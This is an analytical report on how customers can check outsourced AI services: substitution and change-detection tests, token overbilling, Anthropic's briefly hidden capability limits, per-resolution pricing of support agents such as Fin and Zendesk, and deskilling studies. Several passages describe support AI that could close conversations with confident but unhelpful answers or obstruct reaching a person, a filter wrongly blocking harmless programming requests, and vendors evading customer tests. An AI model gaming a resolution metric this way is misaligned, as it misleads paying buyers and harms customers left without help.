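A vendor could make such a test much less effective by using a cheaper model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of answers from a compressed model with 80% from the original, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would mistakenly flag the original alone.

Substitution is also harder to detect because honest vendors choose different settings for randomness, repetition and system instructions, usually without documenting them. A test that ignores these differences will wrongly flag honest vendors, but allowing for them may cause it to miss real substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that two older tests, including the one above, never detected 10% substitution from 200 requests when they had to allow for these differences.

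The company's own method uses a copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. An unusual setting tends to raise or lower the surprise of all the answers, so the method first adjusts for the overall level. It then counts the answers whose surprise is still more than three standard deviations above the model's norm. If a vendor sends 10% of 200 requests elsewhere, there are about 20 such answers to find.

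In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and type of request, the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. It wrongly flagged services that made no substitution at most 6.9% of the time, and the 200 requests cost less than 16 cents. But when the answers were long, it never detected one substitute, the previous release of the same model running on its developer's own platform, even with twice as many requests.

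Unofficial resellers may not supply the model they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 services, used in 187 research papers, that resold access to well-known models without saying where it came from. They tested three of the services in depth. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Of 24 models that the three services offered, 11 failed an identity test based on their style of answering. Such a test can't prove which model answered, and these results are a poor guide to established vendors.

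Customers can't test a model against a trusted copy if the developer keeps its weights secret, as with Claude and ChatGPT's main models. They can still compare the model's outputs with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts on which two possible first words are almost exactly tied. Before a change, the model might begin with "Yes" half the time and "Sure" the other half. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model always begins with "Sure".

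The researchers monitored 53 services this way for 23 days, and 8 of them changed. One vendor confirmed in its public log that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents a year for each service. The study covered only fairly cheap models, and the method can't show whether a change made a service worse, or whether the vendor was running the wrong model from the start.

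Companies increasingly use models as agents that operate other software, and what these agents do may matter more than what they write. *AgentProv* (2026) therefore compares which tools models choose in set situations. In its evaluation, this method distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions.

### Paying by the token

A vendor that runs the right model could still defraud the customer by overstating the number of tokens, because the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus". The model might produce it as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the vendor reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charges the customer twice as much for the same word.

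One remedy would be to make vendors publish the probability of each token, since a model would rarely generate "Damascus" as four tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest division that still looks plausible is computationally hard in general, but a vendor can overcharge without finding it. Using a simple method and a small Llama model, they could inflate the bill by 0.28% to 11.2% without reporting an implausible token, depending on how unlikely a token the settings allowed. This worked at the high randomness settings that people use for creative writing. The paper shows that vendors have an incentive and a method to overcharge, but not that any vendor has done so.

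Their preferred remedy is to charge by the character. The customer can count characters, and the number doesn't depend on how the vendor divides the text. To keep its average profit margin, a vendor would set

price per character = price per token × average tokens per character.

At $10 per million tokens and an average of 0.25 tokens per character, the new price is $2.50 per million characters. A 4,000-character answer then costs one cent, however many tokens the vendor reports. The vendor would lose money on some answers, especially in languages that need more tokens per character. It could still earn more by making the model long-winded, but the customer would at least see the extra words.

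Reasoning tokens are harder to check because the customer can't see the text. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a request that used 2,624 of them, which would cost 2.6 cents at $10 per million. If the vendor reported 3,000 instead, the customer would pay about 0.4 cents more and have no way to notice. A vendor could also pad the reasoning with useless text, which *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls "adaptive inflation", and the count would still be accurate.

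Charging by the character doesn't prevent overcharging if the hidden characters count towards the bill. If they don't, the vendor bears the whole expense of the reasoning and has a reason to do too little of it. *CoIn* (2025) proposes that the vendor commit to a tamper-evident record of the hidden tokens, so that an auditor can check the count and whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer. This requires the vendor's cooperation.

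### What Anthropic told customers about Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use. Software screened each request, and if the topic was cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities into another model, a weaker model called Opus 4.8 could answer instead. *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you* (Toohey, 2026) reported that the company estimated this would happen in less than 5% of sessions and admitted that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, reported that users got a message when the weaker model took over.

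Anthropic treated one topic, building the most advanced AI models, differently. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and users would get no message. The methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model internally. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, a long technical document that accompanies a new model.

Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objected to the hidden restriction as a customer. Ready runs a small travel app and trains AI components for it, which is similar to the restricted work. After a bad answer, Ready could not tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or the restriction had applied. Anthropic put the share of affected developers at 0.03%, but developers could not find out whether they were among them.

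Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and customers' software would receive a reason, according to a statement in Fortune (2026). In a statement to WIRED, quoted by the developer Willison, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

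Customers could learn from the system card that the restriction existed, but not when it applied. To judge an answer, they needed to know whether the restriction had applied to that request. A customer's own tests would have missed the restriction unless they included the restricted topic.

Telling users when a request has been rerouted can help people evade a filter, because they learn when they have triggered it. This is a reasonable argument for secrecy about dangerous requests. But Anthropic already showed a message for biology and cybersecurity requests, so it is hard to see why AI development needed more secrecy.

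A US export directive forced Claude Fable 5 offline within three days of its release, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). The model returned with a stricter filter, which Anthropic acknowledged flagged harmless programming requests more often. Users still got a notice when a request went to Opus 4.8.

### Whether a vendor's influence is a risk

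The US Department of Defense has treated a vendor's continuing influence over its model as a danger to the customer. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported that month.

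The appeals court majority agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law because it considered that designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

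The California ruling was based on the government's motive, so it doesn't show that the influence is harmless. Fable 5's original restriction is some evidence for the government's worry, since it shows that a vendor can make a model less helpful on a chosen subject without telling the user. But Anthropic stated its limits openly and in advance, which a vendor planning secret interference would have little reason to do. A vendor that accepted every term the department proposed could have the same technical power over a hosted model. The risk therefore seems to depend more on who controls the running copy than on whether the vendor has asked for restrictions.

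### A customer's own test set

A hosted model is much easier for its customer to test than a tractor's software is for a farmer. A farmer may need a whole season to test new planting software, but a company can save 500 emails that its staff have already sorted, send them to the model every month and count the mistakes. At 1,000 tokens an email and $2 per million tokens, each run would cost $1.

If the model normally sorts 90% of the emails correctly, about 500 test emails are enough to detect a fall to 84%. Detecting a fall to 87% takes about 1,800. The company can usually use fewer if it tests the same emails each time, because it can see which answers changed. It should also run the test several times at the start to learn how much the score varies when the model stays the same.

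This counts against the strong claim that owners who don't do the work can't judge it. A company that has never built or run an AI model can still find out that one has got worse at sorting email. It also counts against the weak claim, at least for work with known answers, because checking that work takes so little effort.

Several things limit the method:

- Some work has no agreed right answer. A company can't score business advice as easily as sorted email, and people's ratings may reward flattery.
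- A vendor could recognise a fixed set of test questions and send them to the better model. Cai and colleagues call this benchmark evasion. Mixing the tests into ordinary work and replacing some each month would make it harder.
- The test covers only the tasks in it. An update might sort emails as well as before but write worse replies.
- Rare faults escape small tests, as Anthropic's did, although its engineers had far more expertise than most customers.

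The test also detects a decline without explaining it. Explaining it requires information about routing, compression and instructions that only the vendor has, which is a loss of access rather than of skill. Many customers never had the statistical skill to test for substitution, though Gao and colleagues released free software that automates much of the testing. The companies' incident reports and the substitution studies provide no evidence that customers once had this skill and lost it.

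### Fixed versions and open weights

Many vendors offer fixed versions of their models, which are supposed to stay the same until the vendor retires them. The customer can test a new version beside the old one and switch when ready.

A fixed version protects better against updates like OpenAI's than against faults like Anthropic's, because the software and hardware around the model can still change. Outsiders rarely check whether fixed versions stay fixed, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). The paper describes a sensitive test that uses token probabilities, but only 23% of the services accessed through one large marketplace provided them. A fixed version also lacks later improvements, including safety fixes.

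Open weights, which the developer publishes for anyone to download, give the customer more control. A company that runs its own copy decides when to change it, and neither the developer nor a government using an export directive can switch that copy off remotely. The company can also move the same weights to another hosting company, so it can credibly threaten to leave its current one. The developer still has some influence, because the model keeps the habits and refusals it learned in training.

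Running a large model takes expertise and expensive hardware, so many customers will rent a hosted copy of an open model instead. They then have to trust the host, but they can check the hosted model against the published weights.

Special hardware could provide stronger proof. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program and weights it is running. In a trial by Cai and colleagues, it reduced a busy server's token output by less than 3%, but slowed a server handling one request at a time by about 15%. The customer would have to trust the chip's maker instead of the vendor, and the vendor would have to agree to install the hardware.

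## AI customer service agents paid per resolved case

Some vendors now charge for each customer service problem their AI solves, so the bill depends on what counts as solved. The buyer is the company that pays for the AI, and the customer is the person who contacts that company for help. Live customer service is hard to score because each customer brings a new problem and many leave without saying whether the answer helped. An email-sorting model is easier to score because the company can test it on messages whose correct categories its staff already know.

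### From seats and hours to outcomes

Support software has usually cost a monthly fee for each employee who uses it (a "seat"), and outside call centres often charge for staff time. Neither price depends on whether customers get help. A call centre paid by the hour earns more when its staff work slowly, and a software vendor paid by the seat loses revenue if its AI lets the buyer employ fewer people.

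The software company Intercom considered charging for its AI agent, Fin, by seat or by usage. Its head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, rejected both because "the value comes from the outcome, not the activity", she said in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*. Intercom's competitor Zendesk also charges by outcome and tells buyers to think of AI agents as "a unit of labor", according to TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software*.

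Paying by outcome requires a result that both sides can observe. A support vendor can see when a conversation ends, but the customer's problem may still be unsolved at that point.

### What Fin counts as a resolution

Intercom has since renamed itself Fin. Salesforce completed its $3.6 billion purchase of the company on 10 September 2026, according to *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026). Fin has more than 30,000 corporate customers and says its agent resolves an average of 76% of queries without a human.

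The current price is $0.99 per outcome, with a minimum of 50 outcomes a month for buyers who use Fin with another company's support software, according to Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent*. The main kind of outcome is a resolution. As Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, defines it, the customer either confirms that Fin's last answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. The second case is an "assumed resolution", and on other companies' support software Fin assumes one after 24 hours of silence. The rules work out as follows:

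| What happens | Charge |
|---|---|
| The customer writes "that helped" | $0.99 |
| The customer gets an answer, is frustrated and just leaves | $0.99 |
| Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person | None |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | None |
| The customer later returns to the same conversation for more help | Fin cancels the charge |
| An employee corrects Fin's answer before the customer asks for help | $0.99 |
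| Fin passes the customer to a person because the buyer's own procedure tells it to | $0.99 |

The buyer normally pays nothing when a customer asks for a person. But according to Sher, the buyer pays for a resolution if it has set Fin to collect information before handing over the conversation and the customer stops replying at that point.

Some buyers are annoyed that they can be charged for a resolution even when an employee replies. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, bosbeest described staff who saw a wrong answer and stepped in before the customer could ask for a person, but their company still paid for the resolution. A buyer in this position pays for both the wrong answer and the employee's time correcting it. Intercom told an audience that a staff reply would prevent the charge, then retracted this in the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*.

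Vendors have a reasonable argument for charging when a customer stops replying, since many satisfied customers never confirm that their problem was solved. Another user in bosbeest's thread was pleased when confirmed resolutions rose from 15% to almost 30%. A vendor that charged only for confirmed resolutions would not be paid for many of the cases it resolved, and would probably raise its price to compensate.

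### Zendesk's second check

Zendesk changed its terms on 18 May 2026. If a customer has not followed up within 72 hours, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the AI dealt with the request satisfactorily. Zendesk charges only for the conversations that pass, which it calls "verified", and calls the rest "contained".

This should help buyers like Jen18, who complained in the Zendesk forum thread *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* in May 2024. Jen18's company had not changed its bot for years, but Zendesk now counted about 1,300 automated resolutions a month, many of them false, against an allowance of 210. Jen18 expected to pay over $10,000 more a year.

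The checking model reads only the text of the conversation, so if the AI tells a customer that a refund is on its way, the model cannot detect whether the money arrives. Díaz (2026), in *Zendesk AI Review 2026*, found no published accuracy rate for the model, no outside audit and no documented way to dispute a decision. Díaz writes for a competitor, but a buyer can ask Zendesk about these gaps directly. Zendesk does show administrators how it classified each conversation and why, which is more useful for checking than a monthly total.

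Zendesk also changed how it calculates its headline automation rate, which now includes contained conversations as well as verified ones, according to *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). In an invented example with 10,000 conversations, of which 4,500 are verified and 1,500 contained, the rate rises from 45% to 60% with no change in the service. Zendesk relabelled up to two years of past conversations to keep its charts consistent, but a manager who compared the new chart with a report saved in April could mistake the new definition for better service.

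### The price of a solved case

Suppose Fin charges a buyer $5,940 for 6,000 conversations in a month. If 1,500 of those customers gave up, Fin solved 4,500 cases, and the buyer paid $1.32 per solved case ($5,940 ÷ 4,500).

That may still be a good deal. An employee who earns $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on a case costs $5 per case. Fin may also be a better deal than a vendor with a stricter definition of "resolved". Zendesk publishes no price per resolution, but Díaz collected estimates of $1.20 to $2.00, mostly from Zendesk's competitors. If Zendesk charged $1.50 and its check never made a mistake, Fin would be cheaper as long as it solved at least 66% of the cases it charged for.

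The buyer may lose more from customers leaving than the $1,485 it spent on unsolved cases. If 2% of the 1,500 people who gave up left, and each had been worth $300, the buyer would lose $9,000, which is more than the whole bill.

The buyer can estimate the share of solved cases from a sample:

1. List the conversations the vendor charged for. Fin and Zendesk both let buyers find them.
2. Draw 200 at random.
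3. Have someone who knows the products and policies read each transcript and decide whether the answer was right for that customer.
4. Look up what happened next, such as whether the refund arrived or the customer phoned the following day.

If about 75% turn out to be solved, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.06,

or 6 percentage points. The true share is then probably between 69% and 81%, and the price per solved case between $1.22 and $1.43. At five minutes a transcript and $30 an hour, the review costs $500, about 8% of one month's bill. A buyer who does it once a quarter would spend under 3%. So the weak claim holds here, since judging the AI costs something extra, but the amount is modest. Managers of human staff also have to read transcripts.

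The margin of error accounts only for chance in which transcripts are sampled. If reviewers accept one in five of the wrong answers because they sound plausible, they will report 80% of cases solved when the true figure is 75%, and reading 2,000 transcripts instead of 200 won't correct that. Fin sells an add-on, from $99 a month, with scorecards and quality monitoring that could help the buyer find suspicious conversations, but the buyer would still need its own reviewers to check the scores.

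### Effort the price leaves out

Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) explains why paying for a measured task can make an agent neglect an unmeasured one. In its best-known example, teachers paid by test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not capture.

In the model, the agent divides effort between two tasks and the principal can measure only the first. An agent who doesn't mind risk should get a bonus, per unit of measured effort, of

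*B*₁ − *kB*₂.

*B*₁ is the value to the principal of one more unit of measured effort, *B*₂ is the same for unmeasured effort, and *k* is how much unmeasured effort the agent drops for each unit added to the measured task. With *B*₁ = $10, *B*₂ = $8 and *k* = 0.75, the best bonus is $4, well below *B*₁. If *kB*₂ is larger than *B*₁, a fixed fee works better than any bonus. An agent who dislikes risk should get an even smaller bonus.

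A support vendor's measured task is to end conversations without another request for help, and its unmeasured task is to give the right answer even to people who would not have come back anyway. A correct answer often does both, in which case *k* in the model is small or even negative and strong pay for results is sensible. The tasks conflict when ending a conversation is easier than solving the problem, for example if the AI gives a long, confident answer or makes it hard to reach a person. Nothing suggests that Fin's developers do this deliberately, and Fin cancels the charge when a customer returns to the same conversation. But Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* acknowledges that a technically resolved conversation can still be a poor experience.

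Holmström and Milgrom also suggest grouping tasks by how easily the principal can measure them. A buyer could pay per case for the AI to handle password resets, where success is obvious, and leave disputed charges to salaried staff.

### Klarna's change of course

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the best-known case of a firm handing customer service to AI. In February 2024, a month after launching an assistant built on OpenAI's technology, it published results that OpenAI still lists. Klarna reported that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of its service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time staff. Customer satisfaction matched that of human staff, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. According to Fortune (2024), the apparent success had changed how Klarna hired.

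Repeat inquiries are the most informative of these measures because people with unsolved problems often come back, but they don't count people who give up. The comparison with human staff is also unfair if the assistant took the easier questions. For 700 people to handle 2.3 million chats in a month, each would have to finish one about every three minutes. At 11 minutes a chat, they would need to run three or four at once. That is possible, but the figures would also make sense if many of the assistant's chats were simple.

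In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost, resulting in "lower quality". Klarna had stopped hiring for more than a year, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). It then began recruiting freelance service staff, though a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that it would otherwise keep its policy of not replacing employees who left. March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski soon clarified that Klarna was not retreating from AI. In November 2026 Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced another assistant, which shops, handles returns and books restaurants over WhatsApp and iMessage.

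All the performance figures come from Klarna or its supplier. Siemiatkowski's admission is more credible than the 2024 results because it contradicted the company's earlier publicity, but he gave no measure of how far quality had fallen. Complaints to regulators would be a more independent measure, although they would miss dissatisfied customers who didn't complain. Outsiders could also send the same problems to the assistant and to human staff and compare the answers.

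### Who is left to review the answers

Klarna does not seem to have lost everyone who could recognise a good answer. In May 2025 it still used a few thousand human agents through outsourcing firms, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Many of the people with that skill therefore worked for other companies, and the hiring freeze did not remove them. Someone at Klarna also noticed that quality had fallen, though customers' complaints may have made it obvious.

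Other firms could run short of reviewers more gradually. In the illustration above, 4,000 conversations a month are not billed. If people handle all of these at ten minutes each, that is work for about four full-time employees, who stay familiar with the products and could review the AI's answers. If the AI's share rises to 95%, the remaining 500 conversations take up half of one person's time. In *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge*, Forrester expects the best front-line staff to leave or become knowledge engineers, who maintain the material the AI draws on. These engineers could still review answers, at least until their experience of talking to customers goes out of date.

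Buyers of Fin and Zendesk can read the transcripts, so those who can't judge the answers mostly lack skill rather than access. A start-up that has used AI since its first day never had the skill. A firm that dismissed an experienced team gave up the skill rather than forgetting it, since the people who left may still judge answers as well as ever.

### Contract terms

Law firms and consultancies commonly advise buyers of outsourced services to negotiate audit rights, service levels and exit terms. They also sell help with those negotiations, so they have a reason to recommend more than a small buyer needs. The buyer in the illustration spends $17,820 a year on unsolved cases, so $20,000 in legal fees would exceed the first year's saving even if the new contract eliminated that spending. A larger buyer has more to gain from negotiating, and the sampling method can help it decide what its contract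 should contain.

An audit right should cover the full transcripts of billed conversations and let the buyer apply a sample's results to the whole bill. If the parties agree that 25% of the sampled cases were unsolved, the vendor would refund 25% of the month's charges. Without this clause, the buyer can recover only $49.50 for the 50 unsolved cases it found, after spending $500 on the review. The contract also needs a definition of "solved" and a neutral reviewer to settle disagreements.

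A service level should use the share of cases solved in the sample, because the vendor's own resolution rate includes cases where the customer just didn't reply. It should also allow for chance. Suppose the contract requires 80%. A vendor that really solves 80% of cases would score 77% or less in about one in six samples of 200 cases, so a penalty at 77% would often punish acceptable work. A penalty for scores below 75% would punish that vendor only about 3% of the time. The buyer should repeat the sample after the vendor changes its model. OpenAI reported that Zendesk can evaluate, test and deploy a new model in under 24 hours.

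Fin lets buyers set a hard limit on outcomes. According to Díaz, Zendesk by default keeps charging after the buyer's allowance runs out, but the buyer can choose to pause the AI instead.

Exit terms should let the buyer take its transcripts and written procedures to another vendor in a usable format. To switch Fin off, the buyer only has to pause it in the settings, but someone then has to answer the 6,000 conversations a month that it was handling. At ten minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of work a month, or about six full-time employees, and a buyer that has dismissed its service team would have to find and train them first.

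## Experiments on whether people who stop doing a task can still judge it

A company that keeps two experienced employees to review its AI's answers is counting on them to stay good at reviewing after they stop dealing with customers. Theoretical models of skill decay mostly assume that people get worse without practice. Studies of doctors, pilots and programmers give a less tidy answer, partly because they measure three different skills:

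- Doing a task, such as planting a field at the right depth.
- Spotting errors in another's work, such as noticing that a machine planted one corner too shallow.
- Knowing how reliable one's own judgement is. A farmer who feels 90% sure of each verdict should be right about nine times in ten.

A person can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. A farmer who can no longer spot shallow planting can hire an inspector if they know they've lost that ability, but otherwise they will keep approving bad work. Owners who delegate mainly need to spot errors, but most of the studies measured something else.

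It also matters whether the people in a study ever had the skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies mostly observe students and novices, while workplace records of AI use mostly cover skilled people but don't show who is learning what. A study of novices can show that AI keeps people from acquiring a skill, but not that experienced owners lose one.

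### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used this rate to check whether doctors got worse at unaided examinations after they began working with AI.

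In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and used it only on some days. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

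The study measured how well doctors did the task, which in this case overlaps with checking the AI. To check whether the AI has missed a growth, a doctor has to look for it unaided, just as a farmer has to look for weeds that a sprayer missed. If doctors really did become worse at detecting growths, they would therefore also be worse at catching those the AI missed, though not necessarily at recognising its false alarms.

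The main weakness is that the study compared two periods without randomisation, and more than the software changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture.

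The results with AI switched on raise the same doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, down from 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. In an earlier trial, this software had improved detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would have raised the rate from 28.4% to about 34%. The lower rate could mean that the doctors had started to look less carefully both with and without AI, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

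Much of the fall also came from a few people. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Some of the high starting rates may have been due to luck, in which case they would have fallen anyway. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centres that started highest.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study, and listed seasonal variation among the other possible explanations.

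A Norwegian trial is the closest thing to a replication. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that needs no laboratory but relies on the doctor's own estimate of size. The rates in the two countries are therefore not directly comparable, but the changes are informative:

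| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while still using it on other days | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The trial could have missed a moderate effect, though. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2.

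Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right if the decline is temporary and disappears once people stop using the AI. An owner who outsources is in the same position as the Polish doctors, because the machine is still doing the work. But if the decline is temporary, a short period of practice might reverse it for that owner.

Other studies found no harm or some benefit, but their evidence is no stronger. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. That study lasted three years, so growing experience could have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later had better quality measures than doctors trained conventionally, but it used past records of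 only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials and found that AI helps trainees while it is on. Its stated priority for future research is how trainees later perform without AI.

All of these doctors kept doing colonoscopies, steering the camera and watching the screen with or without marks on it. An owner who hands a whole job to a vendor gives up far more practice, so the colonoscopy studies may understate the effect on owners.

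### What airline pilots retain

Airline pilots are a closer match, because the autopilot does most of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varied how much automation the pilots could use, and graded their flying.

The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

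The study mostly measured how well pilots did the task, but it also tested whether they recognised a failed instrument, which is a form of error detection. The results are discouraging for an owner because the pilots had kept their manual skills, which someone who delegates needs least, but were weaker at working out what was going on.

The researchers had no scores from before the pilots' years with automation, so some of the weak skills may never have been strong. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that supervisors can preserve their skill if they keep thinking about the work. A farmer who tries to predict what the planter's log will show before opening it may keep more skill than one who just files the log.

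### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial on how AI affects learning. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

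The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about once in a hundred trials. The AI group was not significantly faster.

The quiz tested whether people understood the concepts, could read code and could find errors in it. The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors, which makes the trial more relevant to owners than most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI did better because it ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. They had not planned to break down the results by type of question, so the breakdown is weaker evidence than the overall result.

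How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
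| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The two people in the last row delegated the writing as fully as the four in the first, then spent a few more minutes asking questions. If the questions caused the difference in scores, people could hand over the work and still learn to judge it. But the groups are tiny. The participants also chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may already have been more curious or more able.

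The trial's main weakness for this question is that none of the participants had a skill to lose. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, noted in its summary that the quiz came just minutes after the tasks. The trial therefore supports the explanation that some owners, such as a young farmer who has only ever used driverless planters, never acquire the ability to judge the work. It provides no evidence that a farmer with twenty years of experience would forget how to judge planting.

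### Catching an AI's mistakes

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, cites Klingbeil and colleagues and Fernandes and colleagues for the finding that people who rely more on AI detect fewer of its errors, without becoming less confident. Relying on AI may make people check it less well, or people who are poor at checking may rely on it more. Either way, the finding doesn't show that anyone lost an ability they once had.

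People's judgement can also suffer when they haven't stopped doing the task. Tsim and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students who saw misleading explanations from an AI made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation. Their confidence also no longer tracked whether they were right. An owner who reads a vendor's plausible but misleading account of a fault could likewise judge the fault less accurately than an owner who gets no account.

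People may also look less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support. Inattention and lost skill can lead to the same missed error, but they need different remedies. A reviewer who has stopped paying attention may improve the same day if a manager tells them the AI is off, while one who has forgotten what to look for needs retraining.

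A direct test of the strong claim would compare people who stopped doing a job with similar people who kept doing it. Researchers could give both groups work with planted faults and count the faults each person caught. They would also count false alarms, since someone who rejects everything catches every fault, and ask how sure each person was of each verdict.

Such a study need not be large. Suppose that people who still do the job catch 80% of faults and those who stopped catch 65%. With 20 faults per person, about 20 people in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference, assuming that each person's verdicts are only slightly correlated with one another. It would be harder to find two groups that differ only in whether they still do the job, because people who give up a job may have been worse at it to begin with.

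### Confidence is not accuracy

Asking people whether they can still check an AI's work is much easier than testing them. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. The share who felt able to check answers to difficult problems rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then fell to 68.1%.

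The samples were far too small for these results to show that heavy use of AI weakens the ability to check it. Only 21, 36 and 23 volunteers took part in the three rounds, and they were not all the same people. The first and last percentages correspond to 18 of 21 people and 15 of 22, a difference that chance could easily produce. Hümmer and colleagues did no statistical tests and had no comparison group.

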